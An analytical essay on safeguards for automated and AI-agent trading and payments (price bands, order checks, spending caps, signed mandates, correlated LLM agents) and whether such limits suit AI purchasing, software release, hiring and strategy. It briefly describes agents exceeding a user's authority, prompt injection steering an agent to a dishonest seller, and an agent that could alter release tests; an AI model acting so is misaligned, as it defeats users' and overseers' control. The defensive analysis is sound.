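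Many of the winning positions were hedges. Suppose a firm owns $1 million of bitcoin and has sold $1 million of perpetual futures to protect itself. If the exchange closes the futures and bitcoin then drops another 10%, the firm loses $100,000 that the hedge would have covered. *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash*, by Jaupi, summarizes a report by BitMEX, another exchange, that found these closures hurt the market makers who supplied liquidity.

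No price band stopped trades at absurd prices. The writer Molly White noted that the Cosmos token appeared to drop from $3.90 to a tenth of a cent on Binance, the largest exchange. USDe, a token designed to be worth $1, traded around 65 cents there while staying much closer to $1 elsewhere. FTI Consulting explains that many products valued traders' collateral at the exchange's own price. At that price, a trader with $1,000 of USDe as collateral suddenly had only about $650, and could lose a position that would have survived at other exchanges' prices.

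Like firms' automatic shutdowns in the Flash Crash, each exchange's liquidations were a sensible defense that made the wider crash worse, in this case by adding to the selling. Stéphane Reverre, writing for LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's owner, also points to the lack of coordination between exchanges. In the US stock market, a halt would have stopped every exchange together, but a crypto exchange that paused alone would have left its customers unable to trade while prices moved elsewhere.

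Competition also encourages high leverage, which Global Trade's *Over $19 Billion Liquidated in Crypto Market* (2025) cites as a risk to the whole market. Hyperliquid's growth had made leverage easier to get. After the liquidations, several large exchanges lowered their leverage limits on some coins, but nothing prevents them from raising the limits again if customers start to leave.

Exchanges can also lose customers over how they protect themselves. The total value of open positions on Hyperliquid fell by nearly half after the crash, while Binance's recovered. Chitra reports that many people blamed Hyperliquid's aggressive auto-deleveraging. If they are right, traders may have been avoiding a badly designed safeguard. But an exchange could also lose customers over a well-designed safeguard that its rivals lacked.

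*October's crash shows crypto has come of age* calls the day a stress test that the market broadly passed, without a wider breakdown like the one in 2022. Its author, Wright, works for LMAX Group, which runs trading venues. The major exchanges did survive, but partly by taking money and hedges from traders who had bet correctly.

The crash is weak evidence that strict rules push risk elsewhere, because crypto markets grew for many reasons and nothing suggests that the Market Access Rule sent many stock traders to them. The crash does show that separate automatic limits, each designed to protect one exchange, cannot replace common limits.

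### Slower markets, human approval and bans

Limits on orders reduce the damage a program can do, but traders are still rewarded for speed. Other reforms would reduce that reward or limit how much programs decide.

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval and then trade them together at one price. If the interval is T and one firm is faster by d, the speed advantage is worth only about d/T of what it is worth now. With one-second auctions, being a millisecond faster is worth a thousandth as much, because it helps only if news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction.

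In the earlier example, the nine firms that want the 10,000 shares at $100.00 would all have time to bid, so they would compete on price instead of speed. They would outbid one another until the price was close to $100.05, and even a market maker that failed to cancel would lose almost nothing. Firms would also have less reason to skip checks in their programs, since, as Budish and his colleagues point out, "error checking takes time".

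The right interval isn't obvious. Budish and colleagues suggest one second in their 2013 paper but use a tenth of a second as an example in the version published in 2015. Fricke and Gerig (2015), in *Too Fast or Too Slow?*, an SEC staff paper, find that the best interval in their model depends on how volatile a security is, how often it trades, and how closely its value follows that of other securities. One interval for every stock would therefore be a compromise. Foucault and Moinas (2018), in *Is Trading Fast Dangerous?*, add that speed exposes slow quotes to losses but also increases competition among the firms that post quotes and lets buyers and sellers find each other sooner.

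Batch auctions wouldn't make order checks unnecessary. Knight's router could have sent unwanted orders into one auction after another.

A speed bump is a smaller change: the exchange delays incoming orders by a fixed amount. If it delays every message equally, the fastest firm still arrives first. The delay helps if something can adjust in the meantime, such as a waiting order that the exchange reprices automatically. The exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 microseconds, which is too short for a person to notice but at least 35 times the usual winning margin in the London races.

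Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, studied what happened when IEX became a national exchange and introduced this delay in stages, in alphabetical order of stock symbols. Trading costs fell on average. Because alphabetical order is unrelated to how a stock trades, Hu could compare stocks that had the delay with similar ones that didn't yet. In this respect, the design is stronger than that of the Market Access Rule study. But becoming a national exchange changed more than the delay, so the delay may not explain the whole fall in costs.

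Requiring a person to approve every order would be far more restrictive. Someone who needs five seconds to read an order can approve 720 an hour. If a pension fund's program splits a million shares into orders of 200, approving all 5,000 would take nearly seven hours, longer than the trading day. A program sending 1,000 orders a second would create 83 minutes of approval work every second. The approver would have to stop most of the trading or click "yes" without reading, as Citigroup's trader did.

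Human approval makes more sense for decisions that are few and large. A person can approve the pension fund's plan to sell, including the maximum speed and the lowest acceptable price, and leave each small order to the program. The program can send unusual orders back to a person if there are few enough for that person to consider each one seriously.

A ban on automated trading would end the race between programs, but investors would lose a lot. Aquilina and colleagues, who criticize the speed race, write that the move from human to electronic trading clearly lowered the cost of trading overall. Regulators would also have to define the ban, since a program that splits up a pension fund's order and one that races to trade on outdated quotes both send orders automatically. The CFTC couldn't win enough support even for Regulation AT, which was milder than a ban.

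The Market Access Rule is a much narrower ban. It forbids brokers to send unchecked orders but leaves them free to automate everything else. Careful brokers had feared they would have to skip checks to keep up with competitors, and the rule removed that option for everyone. It also gave regulators a requirement they could test.

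## Limits for AI agents that trade and pay

The programs behind the Flash Crash and the Knight Capital accident followed instructions that people had written in full. An AI agent instead gets a goal in plain language, such as buying $200 of Ford stock, and works out the steps itself. It usually runs on a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. Banks and trading firms still mostly keep such agents away from live orders, but small investors can already use them.

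### How much agents do by themselves

The most recent figures on financial firms come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published on October 26, 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that autonomous trading remained limited. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix that summarizes the Financial Times' coverage, reported that 80% of the firms surveyed had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades within the next year. The article also reported that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI decide trades.

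Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, so 2% is about two firms, and all the answers were self-reported. Still, the gap between 80% and 2% is far too wide to be due to chance in the sample.

Practitioners give a similar picture. In February 2026, the Financial Markets Standards Board, a private standards body for wholesale markets, reviewed the use of AI in trading. It found that AI had become part of many processes but did not yet operate autonomously where firms deal with the market, according to *AI in Markets* (Lambert, 2026). *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of the firms in another survey had generative AI in production. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), traders said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships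 would protect their jobs for a while. Traders have an interest in that forecast, but the surveys so far support it.

Small investors have moved faster. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood let customers connect their own AI agents to a trading account (Robinhood, 2026). In late September it offered ready-made agents, running on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that by then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, and agents were carrying out nearly 30 million transactions a day on the platform. That is about 200 a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for data as well as trades.

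Other brokers and crypto exchanges also let customers connect agents, and Roberts expects them to offer ready-made ones soon. *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) reports a prediction by the head of the crypto data firm Nansen that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. Nansen works in the industry that would benefit, but the same pressure to keep up with rivals spread naked access among brokers before 2010.

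Limits may speed up the delegation of decisions to AI. EconoTimes' *MEXC Survey Finds 84.8% Used AI* (2026) reports that only 6.5% of respondents to a survey by the crypto exchange MEXC would let AI trade more than half of their funds. More were willing to automate when the question added limits on exposure and losses. These are answers to hypothetical questions from a company that wants more trading, but they make sense, because people will hand over more decisions when they know the most they can lose.

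### Rules that already apply to an agent's order

US brokerage rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, describes FINRA's rules as technologically neutral. Under the Market Access Rule, a broker-dealer must check every order it sends to a stock exchange, whether a person, a fixed program or an LLM produced it. The price bands and the market-wide circuit breaker also apply to every order. In the EU, an investment firm that let an AI agent trade would still need a kill switch.

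These limits catch some of an agent's mistakes. Suppose a customer with $5,000 in an account tells an agent to buy $200 of Ford stock. If the agent orders $200,000 of it, the broker's credit check should reject the order. If the agent orders $2,000 of it, or $200 of the wrong company's stock, the order passes every check because it is normal for the market. When customers typed their own orders, brokers rarely had to ask whether an order was what the customer wanted. FINRA now lists agents that exceed a user's intended authority among the main risks.

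Robinhood leaves that risk with the customer. On its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, it disclaims any control, supervision or auditing of third-party agents and makes customers responsible for all orders their agents place. Such a disclaimer may settle who pays for a bad trade, but it doesn't release a broker-dealer from its own pre-trade checks, which the Market Access Rule requires it to control directly.

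Other duties are less clear. In June 2026, US Representatives Foster and Sherman (2026) and five colleagues sent the SEC 13 questions about trading agents, including whether a customer's use of an outside agent reduces the broker's obligations and whether the SEC had required limits on order size, positions or funding. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), if an agent's recommendations count as investment advice, the legal adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it to customers. Roberts reports that Robinhood compares using an agent to asking the internet or a friend. That comparison is reasonable when the agent only suggests a trade, but poor when it also places the order.

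Crypto exchanges have no shared price bands, and crypto transactions are irreversible, so nobody can cancel an absurd trade afterwards as US stock exchanges did in 2010. Some agents may also have no customer who could set a limit. Ang cites the research lab Transluce, which found that AI agents repeatedly tried to submit trades on the crypto exchange Quidax on September 19 and 20, 2026, but the trades failed. The useful control against such agents is the exchange's check on who may trade.

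### Spending caps and signed authorizations

Customers can set narrower limits of their own. Robinhood's agents trade from a separate account and can use only the money in it. Customers can cap how much an agent trades at a time and disconnect it with a button that works as a small kill switch. They must also approve each trade unless they turn that requirement off.

The separate account limits losses to the money in it, as long as the agent can only use that money to buy shares. Robinhood started with shares alone but planned to add options and futures, and it warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. A customer who deposits $1,000 for an agent that trades those products could lose more than $1,000.

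Robinhood's credit card for agents works in a similar way. The agent gets the number of a separate virtual card, with a spending limit that only the customer can change, and no access to the customer's main card. Much like a broker's credit check, the card's systems add each new purchase to what the agent has already spent and refuse it if the total exceeds the limit. The check takes place outside the agent, so it still works if the agent misunderstands its instructions.

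Suppose the monthly limit is $500 and the customer asks for one pair of sneakers for under $300. The agent buys a pair for $280, fails to notice the confirmation and tries again. The limit blocks the second purchase, because the total would be $560. But if the agent buys the first pair from a fake shop, the purchase goes through. Like the hard blocks at Citigroup, the limit can't stop a bad purchase that falls below it.

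A signed authorization can be more specific. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which the company introduced in 2025, uses signed documents of this kind, called mandates. In general, such a system works like this:

1. The customer's device creates a short digital document that states what the agent may buy, the highest price and an expiry date.
2. The device signs the document with a secret key that the agent can't use.
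3. The agent presents the document when it tries to pay.
4. The payment company verifies the signature and compares the purchase with the terms. If anyone has altered the terms, the signature no longer matches.

The agent therefore can't raise its own limit. The Market Access Rule gives the broker-dealer exclusive control of the checks for the same purpose. The payment company also has to record each use of an authorization. Otherwise, an agent could present one $300 authorization ten times and spend $3,000, even though each purchase was within the terms.

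How well an authorization protects the customer depends on its wording. "Refill my fridge" leaves much more room for error than "one pair of these shoes, size 10, under $300." The customer's signature also isn't proof that the agent chose well. In an attack called prompt injection, hidden instructions on a web page might lead the agent to a dishonest seller, and the purchase could still match the terms. The signed document would at least help in a dispute, because it records what the customer allowed.

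### Breeden's case for looking beyond human approval

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in her June 30, 2026 speech *Agents of change* that it is probably unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. Existing regulation is meant to apply to any technology, but it wasn't written with autonomous agents in mind. In payments, Breeden thought the biggest questions were how users authorize agents, especially for several transactions, and who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

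Approval of each trade is hard to keep. Roberts describes one of Robinhood's own features, Loops, which can run a trading strategy all night. Customers can't approve trades while they sleep, so they have to give up either the approvals or the overnight trading. Even during the day, if only a tenth of the 200 daily transactions per account were trades, the customer would have to consider 20 a day, and many people would soon approve them without reading. Approving the strategy and its limits would be more practical, as with a pension fund's sale.

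Breeden worried that agents in financial markets might respond in the same way to the same events and so make a sell-off worse. Regulators would then need to know whether the financial system as a whole can contain agents' behavior, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly. The possible remedies Breeden suggested studying included building public policy goals into the agents' own objectives and creating a market-wide safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

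Under the first remedy, an agent that holds back from selling to protect the market will lose money to agents that keep selling, so firms would have a reason to remove the goal of protecting the market. A limit enforced from outside applies to every firm, so complying with it doesn't create the same disadvantage.

The second remedy needs a way to detect the faulty models. An ordinary circuit breaker already stops AI agents along with everyone else once the index has fallen 7%. A more precise control would stop only the orders from the faulty model. But one model may serve customers of many brokers, and each broker sees only its own part of the problem. The model's supplier could stop all the agents using it at once, though this might cut off some halfway through a hedge. Foster and Sherman point out that AI developers have so far operated largely outside securities regulation.

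Financial firms may be unable to judge the models themselves. In the UK survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. In 2010, the SEC refused to accept that kind of assurance for pre-trade controls.

There is still time to study these questions. *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms had not yet deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole system, but warned that the risk could grow quickly.

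Some of the study will take place in Project Logos, a simulated market that the Bank is building with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. LLM agents will act as portfolio managers, and researchers will compare their decisions with those of managers that follow simple fixed rules. The researchers want to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), a project page last updated on June 4, lists the work as ongoing and gives no results. Because the project is about how managers divide money among investments, it may reveal more about slow shifts by many funds than about a crash that lasts minutes.

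### Why similar agents can move a market together

A limit on each agent doesn't limit their combined trading, which can grow with the number of agents. If the 150,000 agentic accounts at Robinhood could each sell up to $1,000 of shares a day, they could sell $150 million in total. If all 29 million customers used agents with the same cap, the total would be $29 billion. The total matters a great deal if the agents all reach the same wrong conclusion, but little if they disagree, because some would then buy while others sell.

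Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tried to measure how much LLMs agree. They divide each agent's trading into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is a purchase that depends on the $20 gap. The non-corrective part is everything else, such as a reaction to a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

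When the non-corrective parts are independent, they largely cancel out in a big group. When they are correlated, some of the effect remains however many agents there are:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Here N is the number of agents, σ² is the variance of one agent's non-corrective trading (how widely it swings around its average), and ρ is the average correlation between two agents. The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't contain N, so it sets a floor.

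Ross and colleagues gave seven LLMs the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model per scenario, removed the part that the gap explained and compared what was left. One model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

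| Number of agents | Variance if agents are independent | Variance with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.0111 |
| 100 | 0.00021 | 0.0101 |

Increasing the number of agents from 10 to 100 cuts the variance by 90% if they are independent, but by only 9% with the measured correlation. At 100 agents, the variance is about 48 times what it would be if they were independent.

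The correlation was also higher between more capable models, as measured by general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this is right, a regulator couldn't fix the problem just by requiring firms to use different suppliers. Each firm would also want the most capable model, even if more variety would make the market safer. Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and it has the same form as the brokers' dilemma over order checks.

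The link with capability is plausible but far from settled. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so they are not 21 separate pieces of evidence. A weak model may also answer more erratically, which would lower its correlation with every other model even if they shared the same biases. Some of the models' agreement in the non-corrective part may also be a sensible response to the trends and analysts' views they all saw, rather than error.

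Most of the models were also small or fairly old. The strongest was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none was among the three Roberts saw offered to Robinhood's customers. If the trend continues, newer models could agree more. Thousands of customers choosing from three models will also often be running copies of the same one, and those copies are probably more alike than the different models in the test.

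### When the shared information is wrong

Agreement between agents can be good for a market. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one asset and 100 rounds of trading. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. LLM agents traded alongside "noise traders", which bought and sold at random, and the price moved according to the balance of orders.

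As LLM agents replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to the true value. When every trader except the market maker was an LLM, the average pricing error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the least capable of the three, had the smallest error because its agents placed larger orders for a given gap between price and true value, which closed the gap faster, and not because they agreed less.

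The researchers then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. If the price is 100 and the true value has just risen to 120, an agent that believes the comments will put the value between 92 and 96 and sell when it should buy. With only LLM agents trading, pricing errors reached five to seven times those in a market of noise traders alone. All the agents' orders had pushed the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, 68% of Gemini's orders did, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's.

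This is close to a worst case. The false comments were unanimous, never stopped and included instructions to trade on the lower value. The only other traders acted at random, so nobody with better information could profit by buying from the agents. In a real market, better-informed traders probably would buy from them, although a short seller or fraudster might also spread the false story deliberately.

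Each simulation used copies of one model, and every copy read the same comments. The result also doesn't depend on more capable models reasoning similarly, because even very different models could have made the same mistake if they all relied on the same source. A shared news feed may be a bigger danger than a shared model, and a regulator who looked only at which models firms use would miss the shared feed.

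All the agents in the simulation began with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time and then changed their behavior together. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of correlation across different models in their market. Identical limits could also make real agents act together. If every agent had to sell after a 10% loss, a fall of that size would trigger all their sales at once, much like the stop orders in the Flash Crash.

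### Experiments in which agents herd less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025) reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. They repeated an experiment that economists had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but used four LLMs instead of people.

An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act one at a time, and each gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. They also see the price and all earlier trades. Traders herd when they ignore their own signals to follow the others.

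In the first version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so following the private signal is always best. The price starts at 50 and rises to 70 if the first trader buys. A second trader with a bad signal then estimates the value at 50, which is below the price, and should sell.

In the second version, the price adjusts too slowly because the market maker doesn't know whether there has been any news. After two purchases, the price is only about 58. A third trader, who knows there has been news, would estimate the value at about 69 even with a bad signal, so buying with the crowd is now the profitable choice.

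Across the versions, the LLMs followed their own signals in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The LLMs made the same trade regardless of their signal in at most 9% of decisions, compared with around 20% for people. In those cases, the LLMs tended to trade against the crowd.

The LLMs relied on their own signals even when following the crowd would have been profitable. Hansen and Lee then gave them extra guidance on maximizing profit, including when theory recommends herding. The agents herded more at those times, but still less often than theory recommends. A trading firm would probably guide its agents similarly, so the unguided results may make agents look safer than they would be in use.

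These findings are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal and tested whether it copied the others, while Ross and colleagues gave all their agents the same false comments. An agent that never copies others will still sell when they do if they have all read the same false story. Not copying protects a market only when the agents have different information, and agents that search the same websites often won't.

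One of Hansen and Lee's variations suggests how models might come to share a mistake. The original signals had neutral colors. Making good signals green and bad ones red hardly changed the results, but when the researchers swapped the two colors, the models made very few rational decisions. Apparently, they had learned the colors' usual meanings from human writing and followed those instead of the instructions. The four models came from three companies and are no longer current, so newer ones might not make this mistake. But it is still a clear example of a bias that different companies' models could pick up from similar training data.

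### Which limits help with shared mistakes

Checks on single orders do very little when many agents sell the same stock at once. If 20,000 agents each sell $500 of it, every order is small, affordable and close to the market price, but the total is $10 million, which could swamp the market for a small company's shares. A broker that hosts many agents could add up their orders in each stock and compare the total with normal volume. Blocking the sales would trap customers who have good reasons to sell, so it would be better for the broker to respond to a high total by slowing the orders down and checking what the agents have been reading.

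Price bands help more because they apply to the combined effect of all orders. If thousands of agents sell within seconds, the band stops the fall and gives other traders time to buy. But because the bands move with the price, a stock that falls steadily can still lose about a quarter of its value in half an hour, roughly the loss that the false comments in the simulation called for. The bands therefore protect much better against a sudden shared mistake than against a persistent one.

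The market-wide circuit breaker responds only to mistakes that affect most of the market. If a false story makes agents sell shares in a company that accounts for 5% of the S&P 500, and the shares fall 25%, the index falls by 1.25%, far less than the 7% needed to trigger a halt. A false report about a war or a banking crisis could reach that threshold. If agents know the rule and reason in similar ways, the magnet effect could be stronger in that case than it is among people.

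The effect of a halt depends on what happens during it. If a company denies a false story during a five-minute trading pause, all the agents can read the denial, and their similarity may speed up the recovery. If the story goes unchallenged, they will probably resume selling when trading restarts, and the market will need buyers who rely on other information. A halt gives those buyers time to act, but there may be fewer of them if most investors hand their decisions to similar agents.

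None of these limits makes the agents less alike. Ross and colleagues want regulators to test models in groups as well as one at a time, to find out how alike they are. Such a test could be easy to run, since theirs needed only 64 scenarios with five answers from each model. They also raise the possibility of requiring firms to disclose which models they use. EU firms must already be able to trace every order to an algorithm, so recording the model behind the order and that model's main news sources would be a small addition. During a sell-off, a regulator with those records could see whether one model or one news source was behind much of the selling, and could ask for that model to be paused or that source corrected before halting trading for everyone.

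## Whether the model carries over to other decisions given to AI

AI agents that trade are subject to limits that regulators spent decades developing. Companies can also let AI agents decide what to buy, when to release software, whom to hire and where to invest, but no exchange or price band constrains these decisions. Whether trading limits would suit these decisions depends on what made the limits workable in markets.

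### Six conditions

Comparing the cases where trading limits held with those where they failed suggests six conditions, though these are not an official test.

1. One unit measures exposure. A broker-dealer can add up a customer's trades and open orders in dollars and compare the total with a limit.
2. Every action has to pass a gate, and somebody is liable for the gate. Orders reach a US stock exchange only through a broker-dealer, which answers to the SEC for its checks.
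3. The decision-maker doesn't set the reference value. A trading program can't choose the average price at the center of a stock's price band.
4. A pause is itself fairly safe. Five minutes without trading costs most investors little, although it can leave a hedge half finished.
5. Somebody can undo part of the damage. Exchanges can cancel some trades, and a firm can usually sell shares it bought by mistake, though often at a loss.
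6. The rules bind all competitors. Otherwise careful firms can lose business to careless ones, like the two brokers who both skipped their checks.

Markets meet these conditions only partly, and limits failed where a condition was missing. Citigroup's system had no valid index price to compare the basket with, Knight's $2 million limit wasn't connected to a control that could block orders, and crypto exchanges have no common rules.

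The table applies the conditions to four decisions that a company might give to AI.

| Condition | Purchasing | Software release | Hiring or lending | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of exposure | Yes, dollars | Roughly, the share of users affected | For loans, but not for unfair rejections | No |
| A gate and a liable gatekeeper | Yes, if it covers contracts too | Yes, the release system | Yes | Partly, the board |
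| An independent reference value | Often, a market price | Yes, the old version's error rate | Weak | Weak |
| A fairly safe pause | Usually | Usually | Partly, since applicants have to wait | Often not |
| Power to undo | Often | Often | Partly | Rarely |
| Rules that bind competitors | Few, but little need | Few | Yes, discrimination law | Almost none |

### Company purchasing

Of the other decisions given to AI, purchasing is the closest to trading. A manufacturer could let an AI agent buy parts and supplies while the company's payment system enforces a cap of $5,000 an order and $50,000 a month.

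The system needs to count the full amount the company owes, including future payments. A $400 monthly subscription is well under a $5,000 cap, but a three-year contract at that price commits the company to $14,400.

The payment system also controls only payments. If the agent can send e-mail in the company's name, it might accept a supplier's offer, and the company could then owe a payment that its own system blocks. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the Substack writer meelod argues that an agent that compares vendors shouldn't be able to sign contracts or release payments by default. A company should decide separately what an agent may propose, what it may prepare, what it may do with approval and what it may never do.

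A price check needs a reference price that the agent can't influence. If the system rejects any price more than 10% above the last one paid, eight successive rises of 9% would pass and almost double the price. Comparing each price with the one at the start of the year would catch the second rise. Competing quotes also work well as a reference, unless the agent chooses which suppliers to ask.

When an agent passes some of its work to other agents, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) recommends that it give them only the permissions their smaller tasks require. If an agent with a budget of $50,000 gave each of three helpers the full amount, they could spend $150,000 in total. The agent has to divide the budget among them, as the SEC's example divides one credit limit among five exchanges.

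The three Google DeepMind researchers would also base an agent's limits on its record. A new agent would face caps on each transaction and compulsory oversight, while a trusted one would work with little intervention. They acknowledge that an agent could build its reputation on easy tasks. A hundred correct orders for stationery are poor evidence that an agent can choose a $200,000 machine, so a company would need a separate record for each type of purchase.

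Stopping an AI purchasing agent is usually safe because a person can place the urgent orders. But a missing $2,000 part can stop a production line that earns $20,000 an hour, so somebody has to be ready to take over. The company can return standard goods it has already ordered through the agent, but probably not parts made to order.

Companies have little competitive reason to loosen these caps, since they gain nothing when their agents overspend. That could change if bargaining speeds up. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest that AI assistants may negotiate at ever higher frequency to get their users better deals. A company that required human approval of each offer might then lose deals, but an automatic spending check would take almost no time.

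A cap doesn't stop the agent from buying goods the company doesn't need. The agent could buy ten years' supply of printer ink without breaking any limit. But it can't waste more than $50,000 a month, the limit the company chose.

### Releasing software

A company can't put a common price on software faults, but it can limit how many users a new version reaches. It might release the version to 1% of customers, compare their error rate with that of customers on the old version, and continue only if the two are similar. The comparison is independent as long as the AI agent that wrote the new version can't change the tests or the error count.

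tianpan.co's *The Kill Switch With a Latency Budget Your Incident Never Met* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, gives a formula for the least that a fault can cost:

minimum harm = harm per minute × minutes between the decision to stop and the actual stop

For example, a faulty release might send 500 wrong invoices a minute and take 12 minutes to stop, for a total of 6,000. If only 1% of customers had the new version, the total would be about 60. The time it takes to notice the fault adds to both figures.

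Small trials often miss rare faults. If a company has a million customers, a 1% trial reaches 10,000 of them. A fault that affects one customer in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing in the trial.

Keeping the old version running is usually safe, unless the new one fixes a security flaw. Companies can often go back to the old version after a release, but when Knight tried this, the fault spread to seven more servers. A rollback also can't undo actions already taken, such as sending an e-mail. Few rules require all companies to release software in stages, so a rival might gain a few days by releasing everything at once. But that would put its own customers at risk, which gives it some reason to be careful.

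### Hiring and lending

A bank can cap how much an AI system lends in total and to each borrower. These caps protect the bank but not a person the system unfairly refuses, because a refusal adds nothing to the bank's exposure.

Hiring has the same problem, and unfair treatment is hard to see in any single decision. Suppose a screening system passes 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another that is equally qualified. With 50 applicants in each group, 15 pass from the first and 10 from the second, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, 300 and 200 pass, which is almost certainly not chance, but by then the system has wrongly rejected about 100 people. A company could halt the system when the gap gets too large, but the halt would come late, and the company would need to know which group each applicant belongs to.

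A good reference value is also hard to find. Employers don't learn how the people they rejected would have performed, and banks see defaults only on loans they made. A bank could approve a small random sample of the applicants its system would refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans, but without the test it might never learn that the system was refusing good borrowers.

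During a pause, people can review applications by hand, though applicants wait longer. The employer can reconsider a rejection later, but the job may be gone. Discrimination law in many countries already sets common rules for employers and lenders.

If many employers use the same model, an applicant whom one employer's system wrongly rejects might be rejected by the others too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, warns that a few similar models may come to power many agents, which would then share biases.

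### Corporate strategy

A bad strategy can consist entirely of small, permitted steps. Suppose the board of an appliance maker lets an AI agent run the budget but forbids it to cut any department by more than 5% in a quarter. The research department starts with $20 million a year, and the agent cuts it by 5% every quarter for three years. The budget is then

$20 million × 0.95¹² = $10.8 million,

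a drop of 46%, and the agent has never broken the rule. Profits rise in the meantime, because the savings appear immediately and the lack of new products only years later. A stock that falls 1% a minute gets past its price band in much the same way.

The board could add a limit on the total change, such as requiring its approval before any department falls more than 20% below its starting budget. This would stop the cuts in the fifth quarter. But the agent could leave the budget at $20 million and spend it on new colors instead of new motors. The budget limit would not prevent this, because a limit covers only what its designers thought to measure.

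Other bad strategies involve no steady drift. The agent might drop the second supplier of a part, reduce stocks from 60 days' supply to 20, and sign a sales contract with heavy penalties for late delivery. Each step saves money or wins business. But if the remaining supplier stops production for six weeks, the appliance maker has no parts for about three weeks and owes penalties. Nobody can add up the three decisions in a single unit, the way a broker-dealer adds up trades.

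It can also take years to recognize a bad strategy. If a company's yearly growth normally varies by s percentage points (its standard deviation) and the strategy lowers growth by d points, telling the effect apart from bad luck takes roughly

(2 × s / d)² years.

If s is 5 and the strategy lowers annual growth by 4 points, this takes about six years. If the strategy lowers it by 1 point, this takes 100 years. Even these figures assume that the company knows how fast it would otherwise have grown. At Knight, by contrast, senior staff could see the huge unwanted positions soon after the market opened.

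The board is a gatekeeper of a sort, since directors have legal duties to the company. But small steps may never reach it, and if the agent also writes the forecasts, the board has to judge the agent's decisions using figures the agent produced. The share price is more independent, but it also moves for many reasons unrelated to those decisions.

Pausing is not a safe default either. A company that stops halfway through moving its production may be left with two half-working factories, and one that delays a new product may lose the market. Companies can rarely undo a factory sale or rehire all the engineers they dismissed. Almost no rules limit how fast companies may change strategy, so a company that reviews each change for three months could lose to a rival that lets its agent decide. Regulators would struggle to write such a rule, and they might not want to, because competition depends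 on companies trying different strategies.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends splitting a task until somebody can verify each part. That works well for purchases. At the appliance maker, though, the danger comes from the combination of parts, and every part could pass because each budget balances and each contract is valid.

However, people can approve strategy themselves, because a company makes only a few major strategic decisions a year. A board can keep those decisions and let AI prepare the analysis. To catch changes made in small steps, the board also needs to compare the whole company with its position a year earlier, using people who don't rely on the agent's summary.

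That review should also cover the agent's powers. meelod describes how an assistant can gradually become more than an assistant as one person connects it to a database and another automates the final click, though no single change seems reckless.

### Markets as a model for AI

The researchers who borrow most from financial markets mainly study AI agents that deal with each other. *Virtual Agent Economies* treats the Flash Crash as a warning that a crash among such agents could spread to the rest of the economy. Among other measures, it recommends automatically freezing agents that malfunction and having people review only the hardest cases. It proposes starting with small trials, such as managing a university campus's energy grid.

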